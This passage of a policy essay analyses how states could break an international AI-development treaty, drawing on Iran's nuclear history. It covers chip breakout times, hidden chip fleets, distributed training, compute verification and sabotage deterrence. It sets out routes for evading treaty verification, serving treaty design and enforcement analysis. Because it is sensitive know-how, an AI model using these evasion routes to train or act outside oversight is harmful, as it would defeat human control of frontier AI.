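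The state would then have to switch its chips to training, since under MIRI's draft most of them would have spent the preceding years on inference. In a data centre with a fast internal network, operators could do this by loading different software, perhaps within days. If the agreement had required slow connections between groups of chips, to keep them from joining a large training run, technicians would first have to install new network switches and cables across a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, tells the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that he wants engineers to develop kits that would restrict existing data centres to inference. Such a kit would lengthen this stage, though it is unclear by how much.

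Switching would cut off service to the domestic companies, hospitals and ministries that use those chips. A government might therefore leave part of the fleet on inference and have existing models do some of the research, such as writing code and analysing experiments. Slow connections would not prevent this, because each copy of a model needs only a few chips. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI systems already write large amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company has fully automated its research.

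The human researchers may be out of practice. After several years of a ban on better methods, some would have moved to other fields and none would have recent experience with a very large training run. Small permitted experiments only partly make up for this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes methods that help at every scale from methods that help mainly in large models. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, helped even the small networks of 2016 and is still in common use. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, helps little in small models and much more in large ones. Researchers who had always worked below a compute threshold might have tried such a method and dropped it. After the breakout they would have to test it again at full scale, on chips that the main run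 also needs.

A milder regime would leave the researchers better prepared. As one incremental step, Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. A company under that rule would keep an experienced research staff, and if the rule lapsed, it could increase its research compute fivefold by no longer serving customers.

### Training and deployment

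Once the chips are ready, the formula from the previous section gives the length of the run. At 40% utilisation, one million H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. A million H100-equivalents is about two-thirds of the capacity Epoch AI counts at Colossus 2, so a single existing site could supply it.

| Redirected fleet (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
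|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14.5 days | 145 days |
| 5,000,000 | 8 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A racing state could start from an existing model, which is a little like starting from partly enriched uranium because pre-training is already done. Better methods would also shorten the race. Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold each year, so one year of unused progress would reduce the 14.5 days to about five.

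In other respects the table's times are too short. If experiments and failed attempts took four times as much compute as the final run, a fleet of a million would need 72 days instead of 14.5.

More chips can't shorten every part of the work, either. Each update to a model's weights starts from the result of the previous one, so the updates have to happen in order. If a run needs 200,000 updates and each takes at least five seconds, it will last at least 11.6 days however many chips it uses. Developers can make fewer updates by using more data in each, but beyond a certain point the extra data adds little. In post-training, a model that practises on tasks lasting several hours also has to finish them before training can reinforce what worked.

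Very large clusters also break down more often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of a million H100s would be interrupted every three minutes. Operators can save their progress frequently and keep spare chips ready, but 40% utilisation is an optimistic assumption for a fleet that was serving customers a month earlier. A race with five million H100-equivalents would need several sites even today, and the chips would have to exchange gradients over long-distance links.

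The state then has to put the finished model to use. It would test the model, correct its faults and connect it to the work the race was meant to serve, such as cyber operations, weapons design or further AI research. Running many copies of the model would take chips away from training its successor. As with the work on a warhead, everyone knows about the race during this stage, but the state may not yet have anything that protects it. The length of this stage depends on the model's purpose. A model that breaks into computer networks might be usable within days, while a new weapon would still need a factory.

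### No finishing line

Henderson reports that opinions differ on what counts as a nuclear weapons capability, but that analysts generally accept having enough fissile material for one device as the threshold. There is no similar agreement on the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP figure in the table.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the term "artificial general intelligence" is deliberately vague and that people already disagree about whether it exists. He considers "superintelligence" more precise and defines it as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. But a state might gain a decisive military advantage from AI that falls short of that definition.

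A fixed amount of compute would not work for long as the finishing line. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought concludes that if AI systems took over AI research and rapidly improved their own software, measures based on computing power would soon be out of date for the leading developers. It says governments would also have to monitor the companies' research.

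Neither side would therefore know how close an AI race was to ending. The racing state might train its model, find it wasn't good enough, and have to continue while exposed. Its rivals could not tell whether they had a day left or a year, which would push them to act early and on weak evidence.

Negotiators would also lose a useful target. In the Iranian case, they could calculate how many centrifuges would keep the country a year away from one bomb. They could do the same for a chosen training run, but to stay a year away from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a state could have no more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of those at Colossus 2. Few governments would accept that limit while their economies depend on AI services. An agreement that leaves large fleets of chips in place has to rely instead on the other parties' ability to disable them.

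### The "dry tinder" objection to Plan A

The most detailed argument on this point concerns the proposal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They forbid a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up the next. They hold back software but let their chip fleets grow, partly because more computing power lets developers use large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of smaller ones that reason in an internal code.

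In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson objects that those extra chips would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. He compares the plan to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with structures made of dry tinder.

His numbers come from the project's own material. The world's stock of AI compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that, so it would be roughly 100 times larger in 2033 than in 2030, and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so an explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and 625 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

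Unused methods would speed up a breakout further. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms but makes them publish the results, and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal would therefore already know the forbidden methods. Davidson thinks it could apply them all almost instantly, which is probably too strong, because some would need testing at full scale first. He adds that more countries and companies would have enough chips to attempt a breakout, and that each would be tempted to go first if it feared that another might.

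In a comment on the copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that compute is not the only input to progress. If a week passes between an attempt and its result, more chips won't bring the result sooner. This is a good argument against fitting a year of progress into 14 hours, which would leave no time for such waits. It weakens the general worry less, because a speed-up of only ten times would still turn a year into about five weeks.

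The plan's authors accept that the problem exists. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the deal broke down, the parties would race with perhaps ten or a hundred times more compute than they would otherwise have had. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's critique among the constructive ones. The plan would make whatever the parties build after the deal easy to destroy. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other side. If the deal collapsed, each country would be back to roughly the compute it had before the deal.

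Davidson calls this scheme mutually assured compute destruction and has doubts about it. Detection might take days, and by then the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied the weights and methods to a safe place. Destruction might also come too late if the violator had secretly disabled the locks on its chips or sent troops to defend its data centres.

His greatest doubt is whether the other side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or leave both standing and join the race. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Each would also hold a protected reserve at its pre-deal level, with the United States holding 80% of those reserves and China 8%. Carrying out the threat would leave only the reserves, cutting China's compute from more than half of the American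 total to a tenth of it. The two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which could quickly replace the data centres and would by then make up most of the economy.

As one possible fix, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would prevent hesitation, but nobody could stop an attack triggered by a false alarm. It would also conflict with the understanding about human involvement in military decisions that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

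Other critics doubt that the scheme would be stable or that the host countries would agree. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres do not necessarily produce stability and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign states. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres. Mowshowitz himself does not think this is an especially hard part of the plan, provided the economics work.

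Davidson leans towards starting the other way round, by halting the growth of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that proved a mistake, governments could add chips later, whereas under Plan A they would have to destroy chips that had become very valuable. But he acknowledges that new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. A reply under the AI Futures Project's announcement ranks a version that limits compute among about five plans competing with the original. The trade-off is between slowing an open race by limiting chips and making a secret project harder by limiting new methods.

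### Sabotage and other responses

Samore expected an Iranian breakout to bring United Nations sanctions and demands to stop, and possibly military attacks. Sanctions might work too slowly against an AI race. The racing state would already have its chips, so a ban on selling it more would not interrupt a two-week training run, though it would matter if the race lasted a year. Rivals could respond faster by switching their own chips to training. This would not require attacking anyone, but it would turn one violation into the general race the agreement was meant to prevent.

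*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence through sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. The methods range from covert interference that degrades a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider such sabotage relatively easy and believe MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation.

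The threat is somewhat credible. A large data centre cannot be moved or easily hidden, and it needs a continuous supply of power. Rivals would also have a strong motive to carry it out. Kokotajlo suggested in the Lawfare interview that China and Russia might expect American superintelligence to undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders.

MAIM does not require a treaty, but it is weaker without one because rivals would have to guess which of many large training runs was the bid for dominance. Under an agreement with inspectors and a compute threshold, they would have a clear event to react to, such as the inspectors' expulsion. The attacks that MIRI's draft allows as a last resort would follow such an event.

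To sabotage a site covertly, an attacker has to gain access to its computers or suppliers before the race begins. A government that planned to break out would expect this, and could disconnect the site from outside networks and check its equipment beforehand. If the sabotage was subtle enough to escape notice, the attacker might not know whether it had worked.

An open strike is more certain to stop a training run, but it can't recover what the run has already produced. After Iran's enrichment plants were bombed in 2025, inspectors could not verify for months where its 60% enriched uranium was. A model's weights would be even harder to account for. But the state would need new chips to continue, so a strike could still delay it a great deal.

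Sabotage can also provoke its target. In April 2021 an attack widely attributed to Israel hit Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. In Samore's account, Iran responded by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60%, which later shortened its breakout time to weeks. A state whose AI data centres were attacked might rebuild them underground or spread its chips over small secret sites, making them harder for rivals to monitor.

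Escalation is the most serious objection when the target is the United States or China. Under mutual assured destruction, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Davidson points out that the same fear would undermine Plan A's scheme, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. Strikes under MAIM carry a greater risk of escalation, because the targets would often be on the home soil of a nuclear power.

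Samore thought breakout made most sense for Iran if it could safely disregard the threat of force, and up to 2022 Iran had been careful not to test that threat. The United States and China could disregard it more easily, and they have the largest fleets of AI chips to redirect. A smaller state would need longer to train the same model and would be less able to deter an attack in the meantime.

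## Sneak-out: training in secret while a member

A state that trains a forbidden model in secret avoids the most exposed part of an open race, when its rivals know what it is doing and it has nothing yet to protect itself. For that reason, Samore considers sneak-out much safer than breakout for a government that can keep the secret. Iran and several other states tried to develop nuclear weapons in secret and failed, but analysts can mostly study only the programmes that were discovered, so the known cases may overstate how often sneak-out fails.

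### The nuclear record

The six states that the IAEA had found in violation by 2014 were Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. Acton thinks states hide such work because inspectors are so good at monitoring what a state has declared. Inspectors would probably have noticed if Iran had removed even a little enriched uranium from a declared plant, but an undeclared plant was harder to find.

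Iran's most ambitious attempt was the AMAD Plan. According to Samore, Iranian leaders approved it around 1999 and wanted five nuclear weapons by 2004, one for an underground test and four for ballistic missiles. A secret plant now known as Fordow, in tunnels near the city of Qom, would enrich the uranium, and other secret sites would turn it into metal and shape it. Engineers designed a warhead small enough for the missiles and tested many of its parts, but they never had the weapons-grade uranium for it.

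Iran's secret work came to light in stages. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the Mujahedin-e Khalq, published details of Iran's hidden experiments and of an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Iran admitted the experiments, let inspectors into Natanz and suspended most of the AMAD plan. In 2006 German intelligence obtained documents from Iranian scientists. Iran resumed tunnelling at Fordow that year and declared the site only in September 2009, when Western governments were about to reveal it. In 2018 Israeli agents obtained a large archive on the plan from a storage facility in Iran.

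These discoveries all began with exiles, scientists or spies rather than routine inspections, and some came late. Iran had acquired centrifuge blueprints and parts from Pakistan in 1987, 15 years before the public learned of the programme. Exposure still came in time because an enrichment plant takes years to build. An AI project would also need time to collect its chips, but the forbidden training run might then take only weeks. A three-year delay, like the one between the new tunnelling at Fordow and its public disclosure, would be far too long.

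The record also omits any programme that nobody found, so it cannot show how often sneak-out works. Six discoveries imply about twelve secret programmes if outsiders discover half of them, and about seven if they discover nine in ten. This problem is smaller for nuclear weapons, because a bomb deters enemies only if they know about it, so a successful programme is likely to end in a test or an announcement. Even so, South Africa built six weapons in secret before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and confirmed their existence only in 1993, after dismantling them. A government with a powerful secret AI model would have less reason to announce it, because a model that breaks into foreign networks works better if nobody knows it exists.

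Acton wanted Iran to accept measures for detecting hidden sites, some of which would be hard to reproduce for AI. Inspectors could take samples anywhere open to the public to look for the traces of radioactive material that nuclear work inevitably leaks, but computation leaves nothing comparable. Inspectors could also monitor the non-nuclear materials that go into centrifuge feedstock, to stop Iran from supplying a secret plant, and AI inspectors could do something similar with chips, memory and network equipment. Acton also proposed interviewing scientists without government minders in the room, which would work for AI researchers too.

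### Undeclared chips at a hidden site

A government can carry out an AI sneak-out by hiding chips or by misusing chips that inspectors already know about. To hide chips, it has to keep inspectors away from a whole site and everything that supplies it.

Inspectors would look for hidden chips by comparing a state's chip register with records of what factories made and who bought it. MIRI's researchers expect this to work very well for new chips because few companies can supply what is needed to make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies make most of the special memory the processors use. Inspectors could install cameras in the factories, count parts at each stage of production and check that workers destroy the defective ones. The main gap is China's own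 chip industry, because if the Chinese government were the violator, it would also have authority over the factory managers whose records the inspectors were checking.

Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace, and smuggling provides the best evidence of how many can go missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

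Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legal supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second method estimated the grey market inside China from the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

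The allowance for undiscovered smuggling has a large effect on the result, and it is mostly a guess. The analysts assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion had been discovered, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two sets of allegations, about servers made by Supermicro and chips imported by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the diverted chips on their list. This could be because large schemes are easier to catch or because most smuggling is large-scale, and the known cases are not enough to tell which.

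A treaty would give investigators powers they lack now, such as access to buildings in China. But a government hiding chips for its own use might leave less evidence than smugglers do. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and sellers need customers, so journalists can find the sellers and ask about prices. Epoch AI acknowledges that schemes without a middleman are harder to observe, and a secret state project would not need a middleman once it had its chips.

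Inspectors could not rely on lists of known data centres to find an illegal one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems but estimates that these are only 10–20% of those that exist. An illegal site would therefore be hard to tell from the many legal ones that are also unlisted.

### How much could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies in this range. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement takes effect, that it does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's checks competently too.

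Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed some of the plan's text, describes the general method for locating chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This would locate about 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the project's interval. The essay applies this figure both to all existing chips and to China's alone, but China owns only part of the world's chips, so 1.5% of its stock would be far fewer chips than 1.5% of the world's.

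The project's other figures are in chips, and they measure different things. Its median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is for a covert project before any allowance for detection. The scenario branch about a Chinese covert project uses about 500,000, which is an assumption for that story rather than a median estimate. The project compares that figure with a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Applied to that stock, the 80% interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, which includes both figures. The stock would have grown by the time the deal began in 2030, so each share would correspond to more chips.

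MIRI's researchers have a different, earlier agreement in mind. One of them guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. The table shows what fleets of these sizes could do, again assuming 40% utilisation and 1.4 kW per chip.

| Hidden fleet (H100-equivalents) | Where the figure comes from | Share of 200 million | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
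|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low end of the MIRI guess | 0.005% | 4 years | 14 MW |
| 200,000 | Low end of the AI Futures Project's interval | 0.1% | 72 days | 280 MW |
| 500,000 | Scenario branch; high end of the MIRI guess | 0.25% | 29 days | 700 MW |
| 1,500,000 | AI Futures Project's median before detection | 0.75% | 10 days | 2,100 MW |
| 2,800,000 | High end of the AI Futures Project's interval | 1.4% | 5 days | 3,900 MW |

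The power figures are for H100s. With the B300s described earlier, the fleet of 500,000 would need 500 to 550 MW, and chips made in 2029 would probably need less. Even so, 500 MW is as much as some of the largest data centres of 2026 use, and would require a substantial building project. The government could divide the 700 MW needed for H100s among 70 ordinary-looking sites of 10 MW each, but it would then have to staff and supply all 70 and build network links between them.

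The table also shows why people who accept the same estimate can disagree about the danger. In absolute terms, 500,000 chips is a lot, enough to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft in less than an hour and a half and finish a run 500 times that size within a month. But they are few compared with the 200 million chips in the project's scenario. About half of those are used for AI research, and that half could finish the month-long run in three and a half hours.

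The absolute measure matters if the fear is that somebody will build a particular kind of model, such as a superintelligence nobody can control or a model that could help terrorists design a pathogen, because it then makes little difference how many chips everyone else has. The relative measure matters more if the fear is that one state will gain an advantage over the others. Which measure to use also depends on the agreement. Under MIRI's draft, lawful developers stay below the ceiling, so even a small hidden project could move ahead of them. Under Plan A, lawful developers keep advancing, so a hidden project has to catch up with rivals that have many more chips.

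The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project would be slow. Astral Codex Ten says such a project would need more than ten years before it could win a decisive advantage, and in the scenario the Chinese project apparently reaches superintelligence only around 2044. A reader found this baffling, because in the same scenario an unrestricted race starting in 2030 would need about a year. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a main driver of progress and the hidden project has very little of it.

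A rough check supports the reply, though not the exact date. By the project's rule that every tenfold increase in compute gives a fivefold speed-up, a fleet 200 times smaller would be about 40 times slower, so one year's work would take about 40 years. The scenario's 14 years makes sense only if something else speeds up the secret work, such as methods that leak from lawful research. If more leaked than the project expects, the work would take less than 14 years.

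Another critic of the plan argues from the absolute amount of computing power. By one common estimate, the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. A fleet of 1.5 million H100s would then match 1.5 million brains in raw speed, and the critic thinks this may well be enough to produce superintelligence. Estimates for the brain vary by several orders of magnitude, and a state with enough raw speed would still need to know what program to run. But if the right methods were available, the number of legally held chips would offer no protection.

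Plan A also creates a danger that MIRI's draft would largely avoid. The lawful economy under Plan A would contain enormous numbers of chips and robots. A government that secretly built a better model could try to move it onto those chips, which would provide far more computing power than the hidden site. A country without such an economy would first have to build factories, and its rivals would probably see them.

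### Forbidden work on declared chips

A government that misuses declared chips needs no hidden building, and the site's power supply looks normal. But the government has to deceive inspectors who already have access. Their main task is to confirm that chips supposedly used to answer customers' questions aren't being used to train a model.

Baker and colleagues' compute accounting, described earlier, compares an operator's declared jobs with what the chips could have done. This works only if the declared jobs are real. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out how to check them. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between machines. The record identifies each forward pass (a single run of data through a model) and shows when and on which hardware it happened. The operator commits to the record and can't alter it afterwards. Inspectors'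 computers then repeat some of the work to check that the results match.

The inspectors need to repeat only a small share of the computation. Suppose they check one forward pass in a million, chosen at random after the operator has committed to the record. If the operator falsified a million passes, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of checking at least one of them, and with five million the chance would exceed 99%. A large training run would involve far more passes than that.

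Random checks work only if inspectors can tell a falsified result from a genuine one. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different answers, so the operator has to run software that removes these differences, which slows the computation somewhat. An exact match shows only that the recorded computation took place, not that it was legal, because a prohibited training step can also be repeated exactly.

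One way round this is to approve particular models and programs in advance and allow nothing else. Another is to limit how much information is needed to repeat a computation. To reproduce a model's answer to a customer, inspectors need a fixed copy of the model and the customer's request. Even a request as long as several books takes up only a couple of megabytes. To reproduce one step in training a model with a trillion parameters, inspectors also need the state of the training at that step, which takes up ten terabytes or more. A rule that every computation must be repeatable from a fixed model and a small input could therefore allow inference and exclude most training. Researchers have proposed such rules only recently, and it is unclear how well they would withstand a government trying to defeat them.

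Secrecy is a further difficulty. If the repeated work runs on the inspectors' computers, it could expose customers' messages or a company's methods to a rival power. If it runs on the operator's computers, the inspectors have less reason to trust the result. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a computation without revealing its contents. But in one small experiment, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the computation itself, so at present an operator could prove only a tiny random sample of its work.

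Slow connections between groups of chips would also hinder training. At 10 megabytes a second for each rack, sending an update to a trillion parameters at one byte each would take 28 hours. Developers are working on methods that exchange updates less often and in compressed form, which weakens the restriction. The working paper therefore adds other defences, including periodic wipes of the computers' memory, so that a rack can't accumulate the results of secret training. The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested such wipes on hardware. Its first wipe took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

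The two forms of sneak-out can support each other. A small hidden site could do the training while declared chips, openly running inference, produced synthetic data for it. Inspectors who confirmed every forward pass would find only an approved model answering questions. To detect this, they would have to examine the questions and where the answers went, the records that companies and governments will least want to share.

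Making one route far harder than the other also achieves little. If checks slowed illegal training on 200 million declared chips by a factor of 1,000, the violator could still get the equivalent of 200,000 chips, which is the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate for hidden chips. Beyond a 1,000-fold slowdown, better checks at declared sites would help less than a better search for undeclared ones.

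### Training spread over many small sites

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues allows clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer outside declared facilities. This exemption keeps inspectors out of homes and small businesses, but a government could exploit it by placing small clusters at many sites and using them to train one model over the internet, with each cluster working on a different part of the data.

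The draft already forbade this, but the rule was hard to enforce. If an inspector found one group of chips, it would be small enough to be legal, and its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. The draft relied on slow connections to make such training impractical. Its limit of 25 gigabits a second between machines is slower than the links in an AI data centre but faster than almost any ordinary internet connection.

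MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tests that assumption with a review of published experiments and a new simulator that predicts how well such a network would train a model at scales nobody has tried. Because of the results, MIRI changed the definition so that a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

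Adding a memory limit to the speed limit further restricts the use of older chips, which can be much slower than an H100 but have as much memory. About 50 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips fit under the original limit, but at most 16 of the 80-gigabyte version fit under the new one. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites.

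The number of sites is the strongest part of the argument. A fleet of 500,000 H100-equivalents, split into groups of 16, would need 31,250 sites. Technicians would have to install and repair the equipment, and MIRI thinks it would be impossible to ensure that none of them reported the operation. The United States and China could also demand to inspect suspicious sites or sites chosen at random. The operator could disguise its network traffic, but one site might still contain evidence that led inspectors to the others.

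MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. That seems right for tens of thousands of tiny sites, but a government could instead build a few hundred larger ones, which would need far fewer technicians. Each would be over the memory limit and therefore illegal, so the limit doesn't affect this choice. Inspectors would have to find these sites by the same methods as any other hidden data centre.

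The simulator's predictions are also less certain than the count of sites, because they extend results from small experiments to much larger ones. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, used about 20 groups of machines, whereas a secret network like the one MIRI describes would need thousands. Training might become much less efficient at that scale, which would help the inspectors. But better methods could make such training easier, and the definition would then need revising again.

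### Whistleblowers and spies

Most of Iran's exposures depended on people, and a hidden AI project would be vulnerable in the same way. MIRI's draft would reward and protect researchers who report illegal work. It is hard to predict how many would do so, but even a very small chance that any one person reports adds up in a large or long-lived project.

Suppose each person who knows the secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in any year. With 200 people, about the number of contributors listed for DeepSeek-V3, the chance of exposure is 18% in the first year and 86% within ten years. With 5,000 people, it is over 99% in the first year. These figures are illustrative and assume that each person decides independently. A government can lower the risk by choosing loyal staff, threatening their families and telling most of them very little, but a single stolen archive can expose everybody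 at once, as the one from Iran did.

How long a hidden project takes therefore matters as much as its size. If the AI Futures Project is right that a hidden effort would need more than a decade, then throughout that time spies could discover it or people who resign could reveal it. If 500,000 chips could produce something dangerous in a 29-day run, the project might need to stay secret for only a year or two, most of it spent collecting chips.

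Inspectors could also monitor the experts instead of waiting for one to come forward. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think the people critical to frontier research number in the hundreds. Governments could keep track of where a group that small was working. They could also place auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research, to confirm that these now only make products. American nuclear power stations already have at least two resident government inspectors each. These checks on people and companies would become less useful as AI systems took over more of the research.

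The AI Futures Project thinks that by 2040 new lie detectors and better ways of checking computers would make each government very confident that the other had no hidden project. Without these technologies, it still thinks a hidden project of 500,000 chips would very likely be found, but it is less confident. Today's lie detectors are not reliable enough to support a treaty, so this part of the plan depends on better ones, which may not be developed.

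One critic thinks all this concern is excessive. If the United States and China feared AI enough to sign such an agreement, the critic argues, neither might want to cheat. If one did, the critic guesses that espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing the project. Another reader replied that each government might fear AI and still want a slightly better model than its rival, so it would agree to a lower limit for everybody and then break it.

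Groups other than governments might also cheat. A reader of MIRI's proposal asked what would stop a rich drug cartel from buying unused chips and hiring researchers who had lost their jobs. MIRI replied that few chips would be unused, because running existing models would remain legal and profitable, and that relatively few people have the necessary skills. A cartel would also lack a state's ability to protect a large site from police, although a government that tolerated the cartel could provide that protection.

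### Worn-out chips and leaked methods

A hidden fleet would shrink as its chips failed. If the project couldn't obtain replacements, a loss of 10% a year would reduce 500,000 chips to about 174,000 after ten years, and a loss of 20% a year would leave about 54,000. MIRI's researchers know of no good estimate of the real rate. Another commentator suggests that most AI chips break after about five years of use, in which case a decade-long project would need a secret supply of new ones. A state with its own chip factories might be able to supply them secretly if inspectors were not counting the factories' output.

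A 10% annual loss of chips would be canceled out if training efficiency improved by about 11% a year. That is far below the threefold annual improvement that MIRI's draft assumes, though a small secret group working alone would progress more slowly than a large, open industry. Chip wear therefore protects an agreement only if new methods are scarce.

They would not be scarce under Plan A, where published research would reach any hidden project. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy. A short paper can explain a new way of arranging a neural network, but a huge library of training environments, or software closely fitted to one kind of chip, is much less useful to somebody who has only read about it.

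MIRI would restrict the research instead, but inspectors would struggle to find it because much of it needs little hardware. MIRI's researchers cite early evidence suggesting that about two-thirds of recent innovations came from experiments using less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A government could do that work without breaking any rule about chips.

Testing an idea at a larger scale is riskier. For runs above 10²² FLOP on declared chips, MIRI proposes that inspectors compare the operator's code with a list of approved techniques. An unknown method would be evidence of forbidden research. The project could avoid the check by testing on its hidden chips, but each test would use up computing time on a small and shrinking stock.

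A long halt would also make a hidden project harder to judge. After ten years without lawful frontier research, nobody outside the project would know what its chips could do. Some critics have suggested that international authorities find out by running a closely supervised project with about as many chips as they think a violator might have. MIRI's researchers have mixed feelings about the idea. It resembles the way security teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses, but a project that copied the violator accurately could build the model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

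## Creep-out: wearing the limit down in small steps

In 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in small steps, and it came much closer to having bomb material than it ever had through its secret programme. An AI agreement would also weaken without any violation, because better training methods would let developers build more capable models under the same cap on training compute.

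### Iran's steps from 2019

The United States withdrew from the 2015 deal in May 2018, and Iran kept to the limits for nearly another year while Britain, France and Germany promised to stand by the agreement. In May 2019, according to Samore, Iran announced that it would exceed the limits one at a time, every two months, and would reverse the steps if the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief. The early steps were modest. Iran raised enrichment from 3.67% to 5% and let its stock of low-enriched uranium grow a few hundred kilograms past the 300 kg cap.

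Iran took larger steps in 2021. In January it resumed 20% enrichment at Fordow, where the deal had barred all enrichment for 15 years, and announced that it was installing advanced centrifuges at Natanz. In April, after the sabotage at Natanz, it announced 60% enrichment. That year it also started making uranium metal, the form that a warhead uses.

Iran also reduced inspection gradually. The deal gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plants, but by May 2022 they had only what the IAEA called "regular access". In June, Iran removed some of the agency's cameras. The inspectors could still check enrichment levels, which probably helped Iran as well as its opponents. Other governments could see that Iran had not enriched uranium to 90%, so they had less reason to assume the worst.

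In May 2022 Iran had 43 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, about two-thirds of what one bomb requires, and was adding roughly 5 kg a month. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt 2026) reports that Iran had about 440 kg by the war of June 2025. That was enough for at least seven bombs, by Samore's figure of 60 kg each. The stock had grown tenfold in three years, though no single month's production had looked like a reason for war.

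### Why no single step brought a strong response

Samore thinks the steps worked because they were limited and reversible. Iran could offer to undo them in exchange for sanctions relief, so they gave it something to bargain with while also improving its ability to build a bomb. When Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, the three European governments threatened to trigger "snapback", a procedure in the deal that would restore international sanctions. They held back because they feared wrecking the talks in Vienna, which were meant to bring Iran back within the limits. Samore suggests that Iran may have noticed how much the Biden administration wanted those talks to succeed.

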